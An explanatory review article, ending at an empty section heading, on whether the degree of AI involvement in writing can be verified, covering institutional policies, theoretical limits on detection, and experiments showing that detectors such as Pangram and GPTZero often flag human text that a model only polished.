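# Can degrees of AI involvement in human work be verified?

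## What "degree of AI involvement" means and how a check on it can go wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can correct a document's spelling, rewrite it, or produce it from a one-line request. Journals, research funders, courts and regulators now have rules that allow some of these uses and restrict others, and the line usually falls somewhere between helping with the writing and doing the work itself. Enforcing these rules requires finding out, often from the document alone, how much the model did. People have tried to do this with software that examines finished text, statistical signals hidden in a model's output, logs of the writing process, and the methods courts use to settle disputed authorship.

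Suppose two consultants, Marta and Jonas, each send a client a ten-page report on whether to buy a small company. Marta went through the accounts, formed a view, wrote it up in her second language and had a model fix the English. Jonas gave the accounts to a model, asked for a report and changed some of the words. The two reports may well read alike and may even recommend the same thing.

The client will still care which is which, because they paid for a person to look at the accounts. Scientific venues have a related worry. In 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly peripheral changes in its track for position papers, which argue for a view. NeurIPS (2026) argued that generated text can depart from what its authors meant, so submitting it leaves reviewers to verify it, and that when the text is good, it is unclear who deserves the credit.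 The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, is also concerned about volume. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It will not regard applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original ideas, though it accepts AI help with limited aspects.

In court, the source of a statement can matter more than its quality. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, a person who makes a witness statement represents that it reflects their own recollection, knowledge or experience, and an expert's report should contain the expert's own opinion and reasoning. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* bars AI from generating the content of such statements but permits its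 use in preparatory work. The source matters less for pleadings, because a lawyer answers for them. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* describes a February 2026 proposal for England and Wales under which litigators would declare that they had used no AI to prepare trial witness statements, but would not need to make a declaration for a statement of case that names the lawyer responsible.

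For the benefit of the reading public, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty covers text, images, audio and video but not source code, and it applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

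### Wording, content and judgement

"How much did AI do?" can refer to the wording, the ideas and structure, or who made the judgements, and the rules differ in which of these they regulate.

The European marking duty depends largely on how AI changed the text. The European Commission (2026) exempts grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing, but not summaries or a rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning. It asks for a case-by-case assessment of anything in between. Content that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic once the AI's part goes beyond standard editing.

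ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, from another large machine-learning conference, requires authors to disclose AI help with hypotheses, methodology or the interpretation of results, but only recommends disclosing help with drafting parts of the paper or editing it for readability. A paper whose human authors did all the thinking and left the drafting to a model would therefore break the NeurIPS track's rule, while ICLR would only recommend disclosing the drafting. The rules also differ on translation. The Commission exempts it from marking, ICLR requires authors to disclose it, and the NeurIPS chairs classed it as borderline permissible.

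When a document is supposed to be someone's assessment, AI's role in the judgement is what matters. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, lets reviewers use AI for assistance but not as a substitute for their own reading and assessment. The European Commission has a similar test for AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Publishers must label such text unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. To count as review, people with relevant knowledge must examine the substance, so a spell-check or a cursory approval is not enough.

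These quantities can vary independently. A reviewer might ask a model whether a proof is sound, believe the answer, and then write every sentence of the review herself. The judgement would not be entirely human, even though the wording was. Marta might have dictated her findings as notes and let a model write all the prose, which would make the wording almost entirely the model's but leave the content and judgement hers.

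### Separate passages and entangled text

People often ask a model for help with something they have already written. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to modify the user's own text. The result is mixed text, to which both a person and a model contributed.

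If Marta writes the section on the warehouse and a model writes the section on tax, every word has one author, and a checker could in principle find the boundary between them. Thai and colleagues call such text heterogeneous. If Marta writes both sections and a model paraphrases them, they call the text homogeneous. It has no such boundary, and its authorship would be mixed even if the model replaced every word with a synonym, because each sentence expresses her thought in the model's words. A percentage, such as 40% of the words coming from the model, makes sense for heterogeneous text but has no clear meaning for homogeneous text, and there Thai and colleagues ask instead how far the edited version has moved from the original.

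It also matters who started the text. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the creator of a text, who establishes its basic elements and logical flow, from the editor, who controls its expression and style. A person or a model can fill either role, which gives four cases. Marta created her report and a model edited it, so it is polished human text. A model created Jonas's report and he edited it, which the paper calls humanized text. In the other two cases, the same person or model did both jobs. Li and colleagues want detectors to tell polished from humanized text because policies often treat polishing as legitimate help that needs no disclosure, and often prohibit humanizing a text to get it past a detector. Knowing who edited the document last would mislead here, since the model edited Marta's report last and Jonas edited his own.

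Real documents may go back and forth many times, which Li and colleagues leave aside. Their scheme also has no role for whoever did the judging. It counts whoever supplies an argument as its creator, whether or not they examined anything first.

### Scope, intensity and magnitude

*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines the amount of editing. Editing scope, Q, is the share of words that the AI editing affected. Editing intensity, M, is the average size of the change among those words only, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall magnitude is S = Q × M. To get reference values, Bao and colleagues align the original with the edited version and score each word. A word kept from the original scores 0. A replacement word scores higher the more its meaning in context differs from that of the word it replaced, and a word with no counterpart in the original scores 1.

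Suppose a model changes 80% of the words in Marta's report, but only lightly, such as replacing "shows" with "indicates", with an average change of 0.2. Then S = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it instead changes only 20% of the words, but heavily, with an average change of 0.8, then S = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 again. Someone who objects to heavy rewriting but not to widespread light edits would need Q and M separately to tell the two reports apart.

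We can't tell from the two numbers whose ideas the report contains. The reworked fifth might be a clumsy background section in which the model kept every fact, or it might be the recommendation, with a new conclusion in place of Marta's. Deletions are harder to handle, because a deleted word has no position in the edited text and so gets no label. If a model cuts the "not" from "we do not recommend the purchase", every surviving word counts as unchanged and S is zero, though the report now gives the opposite advice. S could also be high when every idea is still Marta's, for example if the model turned her rough notes into prose.

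### Thresholds and error rates

A detector is software that estimates from a finished text alone whether, or how much, AI shaped it. It usually produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. The false positive rate is how often the detector flags a text that lacks the kind of AI involvement it tests for. The false negative rate is how often it misses a text that has it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

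Every check needs to state exactly what it tests for. For one version of their detector, Thai and colleagues set a threshold of 0.039 to separate human writing from text with any AI involvement, and 0.960 to separate fully AI-generated text from everything else. An essay that a model polished might score 0.3. Flagging it would be correct in a test for any AI involvement, but a false positive in a test for fully AI-generated text. Testing for any involvement also requires deciding how small an edit counts, because a model that adds one comma has edited the text. After inspecting examples by hand, Thai and colleagues treated text as entirely human-written if the AI's changes fell below a small distance (0.03 on one of their two measures).

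The NeurIPS chairs had to make such choices with papers at stake. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that cuts a paper into windows, flags each window whose probability of containing AI text exceeds 0.75, and scores the paper by the share of windows flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% even if a person wrote many of its words. Smaller windows locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. Ten test papers generated by ChatGPT all scored 100% with the default windows of 250 to 350 words. Seven scored at least 90% with windows of about 100 words, and none did with windows of about 50 words. The chairs chose 100 words, accepting that they would miss some generated papers in order to reduce the risk of false accusations. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

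Researchers often summarise a detector's performance in a single figure. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones no institution would use, so Li and colleagues also report the share of positives a detector catches while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of negatives. The two measures can differ widely. One detector in their comparison had an AUROC of about 0.96 but caught none of the polished or fully generated texts at the 1% limit.

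F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are positives, and recall, the share of positives that the detector flags. A harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays low if either value is low. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of positives in the pool, so F1 does too.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A detector examines 1,000 texts.

| Kind of text | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
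|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched by AI | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Lightly polished by AI | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| AI-written | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 255 |

Of the 255 flagged texts, only 90, about 35%, are AI-written. An institution that treated every flag as proof of AI authorship would be wrong nearly two times in three. The 1% error rate on untouched text accounts for only 5 of the 165 false flags, and polished texts account for the other 160. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate of AI-written text. If only 20 of the 1,000 texts were AI-written and 580 were untouched, the detector would flag about 184, of which 18, about a tenth, would be AI-written.

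This detector's false positive rate depends on the rule it is used to enforce. Under a rule against any AI use, it wrongly flags 5 of the 500 texts that comply, or 1%, and misses half of the texts that break the rule. Under a rule against AI-written text, it wrongly flags 165 of the 900 that comply, about 18%, and misses a tenth of those that break the rule. A vendor who advertises 1% and an author who complains of 18% could both be right about the same software. The detector's F1 score is 0.66 for any AI use and 0.51 for AI authorship. Flagging all 1,000 texts without reading them would score 0.67 for any AI use, so the 0.66 is less impressive than it looks.

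### The finished work and the record of its making

Detectors work from the finished text. Marta can offer different evidence: her draft in uncorrected English, saved before the model processed it. A provenance record, such as a version history, a keystroke log or signed metadata, is also this kind of evidence, recorded while the work was under way.

NeurIPS used both a detector and version histories. The chairs conceded that authors who use AI heavily but believe they are doing so responsibly are often indistinguishable from authors who break the rule. Where the score from the Pangram detector was strong but not decisive, they let authors appeal with a version history that marked three points: the paper before AI, the paper just after the most substantive AI edits, and the paper as submitted. The authors had to show that the AI edits introduced no new substantive content. Comparing two dated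 drafts gives far more direct evidence of who created the text than a detector score does.

Anyone can look for evidence in the finished work, even years later and without the author's help. Any conclusion drawn from it is still an inference from patterns, and Bao and colleagues warn that their own estimates do not establish authorship or provenance with certainty and should not be the sole basis for high-stakes decisions. A watermark is a statistical signal that a provider builds into a model's word choices. It enters the text as the model writes, but the checker has to recover it from whatever text survives. A provenance record shows the order of events only if somebody was recording and the events passed through the recording tool. If Jonas read a model's report off his phone and typed it into a document that logs every keystroke, the log would show his typing but not the model's involvement.

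## What a finished text can reveal in theory

Suppose Marta wrote a report and had a model polish it, while Jonas had a model write his and then edited it, and both reports contain the same paragraph word for word. A detector that sees only the text must give both paragraphs the same score, so if the score is right for Marta, it is wrong for Jonas. Statisticians call a quantity like this non-identifiable, because different values could have produced the same data. A better detector wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the text.

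Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, distinguishes the full history of a document from the finished text. "AI-written" describes some feature of the history, which a detector has to infer from the text. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a tool for recording how people write with AI, concludes that a check on the finished text cannot distinguish permitted polishing of a human draft from AI generation followed by human editing. That holds for any text both processes could produce. Detectors might still be right most of the time if the two processes usually produce different texts.

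In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) calculate the smallest worst-case error that an estimate of the human contribution can have. If D is the gap between the largest and smallest human contribution among all the histories that could have produced the evidence, any estimate must be off by at least D/2 for some of those histories. For example, if the human contribution could have been 0.9 or 0.1, D is 0.8. An estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.4 in either case, and moving it closer to one value moves it further from the other.

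The bound still applies if the checker also has the prompt, because the person might have pasted the prompt from an earlier conversation with a model. A stronger model doesn't lower the bound either. Amin and colleagues write that such a model "learns which history is typical, not which one occurred."

### The best estimate is an average

Knowing which history is typical is still useful to someone who has to give a number. In the setting that Thai and colleagues study, X is the unseen original, y is the edited text and Δ(X, y) is the size of the change between them, from 0 to 1. The best prediction from the edited text alone is

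E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y],

the average size of the change across all the cases in which the edited text came out as y. "Best" here means that it has the smallest average squared error.

Suppose 80% of the people who submit a certain text had edits of size 0.1, and the other 20% had edits of size 0.9. The estimate that minimises the average squared error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which is too high by 0.16 for the light editors and too low by 0.64 for the heavy ones. Judged by this estimate, everyone would pass a limit of 0.3, including the heavy editors who far exceeded it, and everyone would fail a limit of 0.2, including the light editors who complied. Minimising the average absolute error instead would give an estimate of 0.1, which is exactly right for the light editors but too low by 0.8 for the heavy ones.

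The estimate also depends on how other people work. If heavy rewriting became as common in the group as light editing, the best estimate for the same text would rise from 0.26 to 0.5. Someone who had made only light edits would see their score nearly double, though their own work hadn't changed. A detector trained on the earlier group would still output 0.26. Thai and colleagues produced the edited texts in their main training set by having a model change human drafts in a single pass, using prompts from a list of 303. Their detector is trained to predict the average change for texts like these, not to reconstruct the original. The right average may be different for people who work in other ways. Amin and colleagues accept that average-case estimates can be accurate, but only while working habits are stable.

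A score can also measure something other than human contribution. Amin and colleagues examined a measure of human contribution that Xie and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2026. It uses surprisal, which is higher when a language model assigns a token (a word or part of a word) a lower probability. When only the finished text is available, the estimated minimum human contribution is 1 − b/s, where s is the text's average surprisal per token and b is a constant for the model. The reasoning is that a model writing alone would produce more predictable text. Amin and colleagues took 300 AI-written news articles and appended to each one eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11", which are hard to predict but add nothing to the news. The estimate rose for every article, and the average rose from 0.36 to 0.68.

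### How much two kinds of text overlap

Long texts rarely match word for word, so comparing two writing processes means comparing how likely each is to produce any given text. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart these two probability distributions are. If the first process produces text x with probability P(x) and the second with probability Q(x), then TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both processes.

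Schnell shows that an ideal detector, which knows both distributions exactly, has an average error of (1 − TV)/2 when the two sources are equally common, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions. The detector can be certain about a particular text only if one of the sources could not have produced it, which Schnell calls an audacious claim to make about ordinary human prose.

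Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived an upper limit on AUROC, the measure of how well a detector ranks texts:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

This bound holds because, at any threshold, the share of positives a detector catches can exceed the share of negatives it wrongly flags (the false positive rate) by at most TV. Plotting the highest possible share caught against the false positive rate gives a line that starts at TV, rises one for one until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The bound is the area under this line.

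| TV | Lowest possible average error | Highest possible AUROC | Most positives caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models got better at imitating people, and their estimates for the GPT-2 family were indeed lower for larger models. To make these estimates, they had to simplify the texts drastically by sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups. More recent evidence suggests that unedited AI text is still easy to tell apart from human text. The inequality also lets us infer a minimum TV from a detector's performance. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and wrongly flags almost no human texts, TV must be at least about 0.97. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026)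 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did that well on English texts that were either fully AI-generated or fully human.

Most rules require distinguishing human drafts that a model polished, like Marta's, from AI drafts that a person edited, like Jonas's. The bound applies here too, because it holds for any two distributions. These two kinds of text probably overlap more than raw AI prose and untouched human prose do. Both contain some of a model's phrasing and some of a person's, so a clue that separates the unmixed kinds may turn up in both. If Marta and Jonas also ran their finished reports through the same rewriting model, TV could only fall or stay the same, because applying the same process to both can't create new differences between them.

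The theorem doesn't give the size of TV for this pair, but Desai and colleagues provide a rough floor for a similar one. They asked models to judge who had supplied a text's ideas, regardless of who had written the prose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 credited a person for 99% of the texts in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas, and credited a model for 89% of the fully AI-generated texts. TV between those two collections is therefore at least about 0.88. However, the AI texts had not been revised by an editor like Jonas, and some of the polished texts had changed very little. The collections also came from a mixture of datasets, so differences in subject or genre may have made them easier to tell apart.

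A value of TV for one population may not hold for another. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing carefully in a second language are different sources, and that model output varies with the version and prompt. A detector for general use has to work for the pairs of human and model distributions that overlap most, and those pairs may be untested.

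### More sentences or more documents

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a checker often has more than one sample. They proved that if the samples are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², so if the TV between single samples is halved, a checker needs about four times as many.

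Suppose the only clue is a phrase that appears in 60% of reports by people who edit AI drafts and 40% of reports by people who have AI polish their own drafts. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and a guess based on one report is wrong 40% of the time. With 25 independent reports from the same person, a checker who counts how many contain the phrase would be wrong about 15% of the time. With 100 reports, the error falls to about 2%.

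This is consistent with the bound from Sadasivan and colleagues, which applies to the collection once TV is measured between collections. The result depends on whether real samples meet the conditions. Chakraborty and colleagues count sentences as samples, but the sentences of one report share a topic, an author and often a prompt. If a model writes Jonas's first paragraph in a cautious tone and keeps that tone, the later paragraphs add little new evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues account for this in a second theorem, which requires more sentences when the dependence between them is stronger or the dependent groups are larger. Both theorems assume that every sentence has the same kind of source. If Jonas wrote the tax section himself and took the rest from a model, the question of which source produced all the sentences has no correct answer.

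Chakraborty and colleagues' motivating example was a social media account with many posts. Twenty-five reports that Jonas wrote for different clients would likewise be closer to independent than 25 paragraphs of one report. But this would help only if he worked the same way each time, and the result would describe his usual practice, which he may not have followed for the report in dispute.

More documents can also make a wrong estimate look more certain. Suppose Marta's second-language English resembles edited AI drafts more closely than the polished human drafts in the checker's reference sample. Each additional report would push the estimate in the same wrong direction. Adding reports reduces random error, but it can't correct a reference sample that leaves out people like her.

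Schnell suggests getting new evidence by asking questions, each of which can depend on the last answer, as in Alan Turing's imitation game. The client could ask Jonas why he accepted a particular figure in the accounts. His answer would show whether he understands the report now, but he might have studied it only after the client complained.

### Ideas after the wording has changed

If Jonas retypes a model's report, he preserves all the evidence in its wording, but putting the model's argument into his own words removes most of it. The remaining evidence is in the choice of points, their order, the supporting details and what the report leaves out.

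A finished text usually offers less evidence of who decided what to say than of who chose the words. A ten-page report contains thousands of words but perhaps only a few dozen decisions about what to say, and many of those would be the same whoever made them. For example, any competent reader of a company's accounts would mention falling sales. A bare recommendation to buy the company contains almost no evidence of who or what produced it.

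In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) nevertheless built a detector for the source of ideas. It reduces a document to an outline that gives each item a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. They trained it on paraphrased outlines of about a million web documents, so that it would have to rely on the content. Because they had no large collection of documents with known sources of ideas, they used Pangram's labels for who wrote the prose and assumed that the ideas usually came from the same source.

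In a test of IdeaLens on AI ideas in human words, 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories they hadn't seen. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the human-written stories (95% confidence interval 54% to 79%), while Pangram 4, which looks at the prose, flagged 8%. Desai and colleagues later gave the same stories to general-purpose models. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of them, and five other leading closed models did so in 30% to 80%. The source of ideas is therefore harder for most detectors to infer than the source of wording, but putting a model's plan into one's own words doesn't reliably hide its origin.

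Rajendhran and colleagues also found that the ideas their detector associates with AI tend to include details that could apply to almost anything and numbers without the context needed to use them. These ideas often go beyond the evidence and leave out drawbacks. In a report like Jonas's, such an idea might be praise for the company's "operational efficiency" where someone who had read the accounts would mention that the warehouse lease ends in March.

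Jonas could add the lease himself, and additions like this seem to affect detection. Of the 16 stories that IdeaLens missed, 12 had speculative or fantasy elements, and the missed stories generally followed their outlines but added new events or details of the imagined world. When Rajendhran and colleagues gave the detector full stories instead of outlines, it flagged only 6%. They suspect this is because the full text shows more of what the writers added. All 50 stories followed complete AI plans, so they are little evidence about someone who borrows one argument from a model and works out the rest.

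In a test of the opposite case, models wrote documents from human plans of increasing detail. The share that IdeaLens flagged fell from 95% when the prompt gave only a topic to 7% when it gave a full human outline. When the plans were between these extremes, some ideas were the person's and some the model's, so neither "human" nor "AI" was the correct label. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how finely to divide authorship when people and models repeatedly revise each other's ideas.

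Even with a perfect detector of ideas, the client couldn't tell whether Jonas had checked the model's argument against the accounts before he signed the report.

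## Experiments with detectors that ask only whether AI was used

Most of the detectors that researchers have tested give a yes-or-no result for whether a model wrote a text. They don't determine who supplied the ideas. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing.

### How the detectors work

A language model can assign a probability to each word of a text, given the words before it. The simplest detector, LogLikelihood, averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

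L = (1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of words and wᵢ is the i-th word. Models tend to produce words they assign a high probability, so a high L suggests that a model wrote the text. Many papers instead report perplexity, exp(−L), which is low when a text is predictable.

Polishing tends to raise L, which makes a sentence look more like a model's even if it still reports the same fact. Suppose Marta writes that the accounts "tell" a fall in sales, and a model changes the verb to "show". If the detector's model gives "tell" a probability of 0.01 and "show" a probability of 0.4, the change raises L by about 0.18 in a 20-word sentence, ignoring any effect on later words.

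Later detectors refine this idea. GLTR uses each word's rank in the model's list of likely next words. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives a model might have chosen, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) points out that scores like these still depend on how fluent and polished the writing is, whoever wrote it.

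A classifier is a neural network trained on many texts labelled "human" or "AI" until it can predict the labels. Several older ones adapt RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used, was trained on human texts and AI texts written to match them closely, so that it couldn't rely on differences in topic.

Neither design has a category for lightly edited text. A classifier trained on only two labels must assign one of them to Marta's polished report, and which one depends on what it happened to learn from unmixed texts. Its score doesn't solve the problem, because it measures how strongly a text resembles the AI examples, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model wrote half the text.

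### Polishing 300 human texts

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how these detectors classify human writing polished by AI. They took 300 human texts, 50 each from blogs, emails, news, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches, and had five language models polish them. Some prompts specified a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and others specified a percentage of words to change, from 1% to 75%. After they discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much, the resulting dataset, APT-Eval, had about 15,000 texts. In one "extremely minor" edit, GPT-4o added commas to a chatty account of someone's week, capitalised a stray "i" and changed "3:00am" to "3:00 AM".

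Researchers ran twelve detectors on a collection of untouched and AI-polished texts. One detector, GLTR, flagged 6.83% of the untouched texts, but 40.87% of those with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. It flagged 26.85% even when the prompt allowed changes to only 1% of the words.

Many of the detectors also flagged light and heavy polishing at similar rates. RoBERTa-large, a classifier, flagged 47.69% of texts with minor polishing and 51.98% of texts with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% of texts whether the model was instructed to change 1% or 75% of the words. Someone who used either detector to enforce a limit on AI editing would penalise light and heavy editors at nearly the same rate.

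The commercial detectors did badly too. After extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, an older and smaller model, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts as AI, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Saha and Feizi set each detector's threshold to give the highest accuracy on purely human and purely AI text. This put Pangram's threshold at 0.01 and GPTZero's at 0.03, so a polished text that Pangram scored at 0.02 counted as AI.

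Llama 2 also made larger edits than the prompt requested. Its "extremely minor" edits had a mean distance of 0.41 from the original, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4o. This complicates Saha and Feizi's conclusion that detectors penalise people who use older models, since Llama 2 changed the text more. The results for major polishing still give that conclusion some support. GPT-4o made larger changes than Llama 2 in that test, yet the twelve detectors flagged an average of 32% of GPT-4o's texts and 50% of Llama 2's.

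### Refined and newly written abstracts

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used newer detectors and a more ordinary threshold of 0.5 in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013–15, before people could write with chatbots. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three more versions of each abstract: one refined using only the original abstract, one refined using the full article as well, and one newly written from the article alone. The table gives the share of each version that Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged.

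| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| Refined with the article at hand | 80% | 45% | 82% | 51% |
| New, written from the article | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |

Karr and colleagues describe the first kind of refinement as light editing and use it to represent help that guidelines allow. However, their prompt asked the model to rewrite the abstract, with at least some changes, to improve the prose and make it sound more human. The model could recast every sentence, which goes far beyond correcting grammar, and they acknowledge that the prompt represents generative rewriting. Pangram's 64% flag rate would be a false positive rate at a venue that lets a model rewrite an author's prose, but a venue that allows only copy-editing might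 consider many of those flags correct.

The flags on recent original abstracts may not be errors, because some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores, so theology's style might explain part of the gap. But neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013–15, so style alone is an unlikely explanation unless theologians have changed how they write.

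Changing the threshold would not have helped much, since raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of recent refined abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85% to 80%. The detector was very good at detecting AI use. In the 2013–15 set, its AUROC for telling refined abstracts from originals was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But its scores did not show whether the author or the model had supplied the content. Detection could also be evaded with rewriting tools sold to lower detection scores, which cut the share of AI-produced abstracts that either detector flagged to below 4%.

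### Four levels of editing in peer reviews

Peer review is a natural test because conferences often let reviewers use AI to improve their English but not to form their opinions. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, built a benchmark of 788,984 reviews, half by people and half by models, and tested 18 open-source detectors on it, of which Binoculars did best overall. They also built their own detector, Anchor, which has models review the same paper and measures how similar in meaning the suspect review is to theirs.

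For the editing test, GPT-4o revised human reviews from 2021 at four levels. The table shows the share of revised reviews that the detectors flagged at thresholds meant to flag 1% of untouched human reviews. The last row shows the share of reviews written entirely by GPT-4o that the same detectors caught in the main test.

| Editing by GPT-4o | Binoculars | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2.7% | 2.6% |
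| Moderate | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Extensive | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Maximum | 26.4% | 82.3% |
| Wholly AI-written | 45.2% | 88.8% |

Unlike most detectors in APT-Eval, Binoculars and Anchor both responded to the amount of editing, and they flagged few lightly edited reviews. However, Binoculars missed more than half of the reviews that GPT-4o had written from scratch. Anchor caught most of those, but it flagged reviews with maximum editing almost as often, even though each had started as a person's assessment of the paper.

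Yu and colleagues also had a model condense human reviews into bullet points and then write full reviews from those points. At the same threshold, Anchor flagged only 18.6% of these reviews, although a model had written every sentence. This makes sense because Anchor compares content, and the points came from people. It is harder to explain why Anchor flagged so many reviews with maximum editing. GPT-4o may have added its own points while rewriting, or Anchor may be more sensitive to wording than its design suggests.

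### Enforcing a rule that allows polishing

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) examined whether a conference could use detectors to enforce such a rule. (The first author is Rounak Saha; Shoumik Saha co-wrote the APT-Eval paper.) They had models polish 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, with instructions to improve grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the structure, meaning and technical content. To keep the edits modest, they discarded any version more than 25% longer than the original. They also had models write new reviews of the same papers, some from scratch and some from a person's key points.

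Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The most lenient way to enforce the rule is to penalise only reviews labelled "AI". In the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram gave that label to 97% to 99% of the reviews that models had written from scratch, and GPTZero to about 96%. Pangram gave it to none of the untouched human reviews, and GPTZero to 1%. But Pangram also gave it to 3.1% of the polished reviews, which obeyed the rule, and GPTZero to 3.4%. Saha and colleagues checked these flagged reviews by hand and found no new technical content in them.

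NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had written their own review and had a model polish it, an error rate of 3% would have meant about 2,250 wrongful accusations. The actual number would depend on how many reviewers polish, and on whether a flag leads to a penalty or only to a question. The error rate also varied with the polishing model, which a conference can't observe. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3. GPTZero's rates were 1.3% and 9.2%.

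The two products differed widely in how often they gave polished reviews the middle label, "Mixed". Pangram labelled about 22% of them "Mixed" and 75% "Human", while GPTZero labelled about 86% "Mixed" and 10.5% "Human". If Pangram were used to enforce a ban on all AI use, it would miss about three-quarters of the polished reviews. "Mixed" also didn't reliably identify reviews that expressed human ideas in a model's words. When a model that had the paper expanded a person's key points into a full review, Pangram labelled 93% of the reviews "AI" and only 6% "Mixed".

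Some reviewers who use AI only to polish their writing may break the rule unintentionally. Saha and colleagues found that models often added new criticisms or suggestions if the prompt included the paper, set a generous word limit or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. Pangram labelled about a fifth of the reviews polished in this way "AI". It is unclear whether such a label is an error, because the reviewer would have asked only for better English, but some of the judgements in the review would have come from the model.

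Milder tools led to fewer "AI" labels. When Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". Translating reviews into another language and back produced "AI" labels at rates of 1% or more.

A RoBERTa classifier trained on peer reviews flagged only 1.4% of polished reviews and caught nearly all the AI-written ones when its training data included text from the same models. When the researchers left Qwen out of the training data, the classifier flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen had polished. They concluded that none of the methods was accurate enough to enforce a rule that allows only polishing. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that polished human reviews were the only category on this benchmark that a newer detector handled badly, and that it often labelled them "AI".

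These error rates shouldn't be applied to whole papers, such as those in the NeurIPS position paper track. The reviews averaged about 350 words, so most fitted into a single Pangram window, whereas a paper contains many. If errors in different windows were independent, a paper that a model had only polished would almost never have most of its windows flagged. But a writing style that causes an error in one window might well cause errors in the others, and Saha and colleagues had no data on that.

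### Near-zero errors on unmixed text

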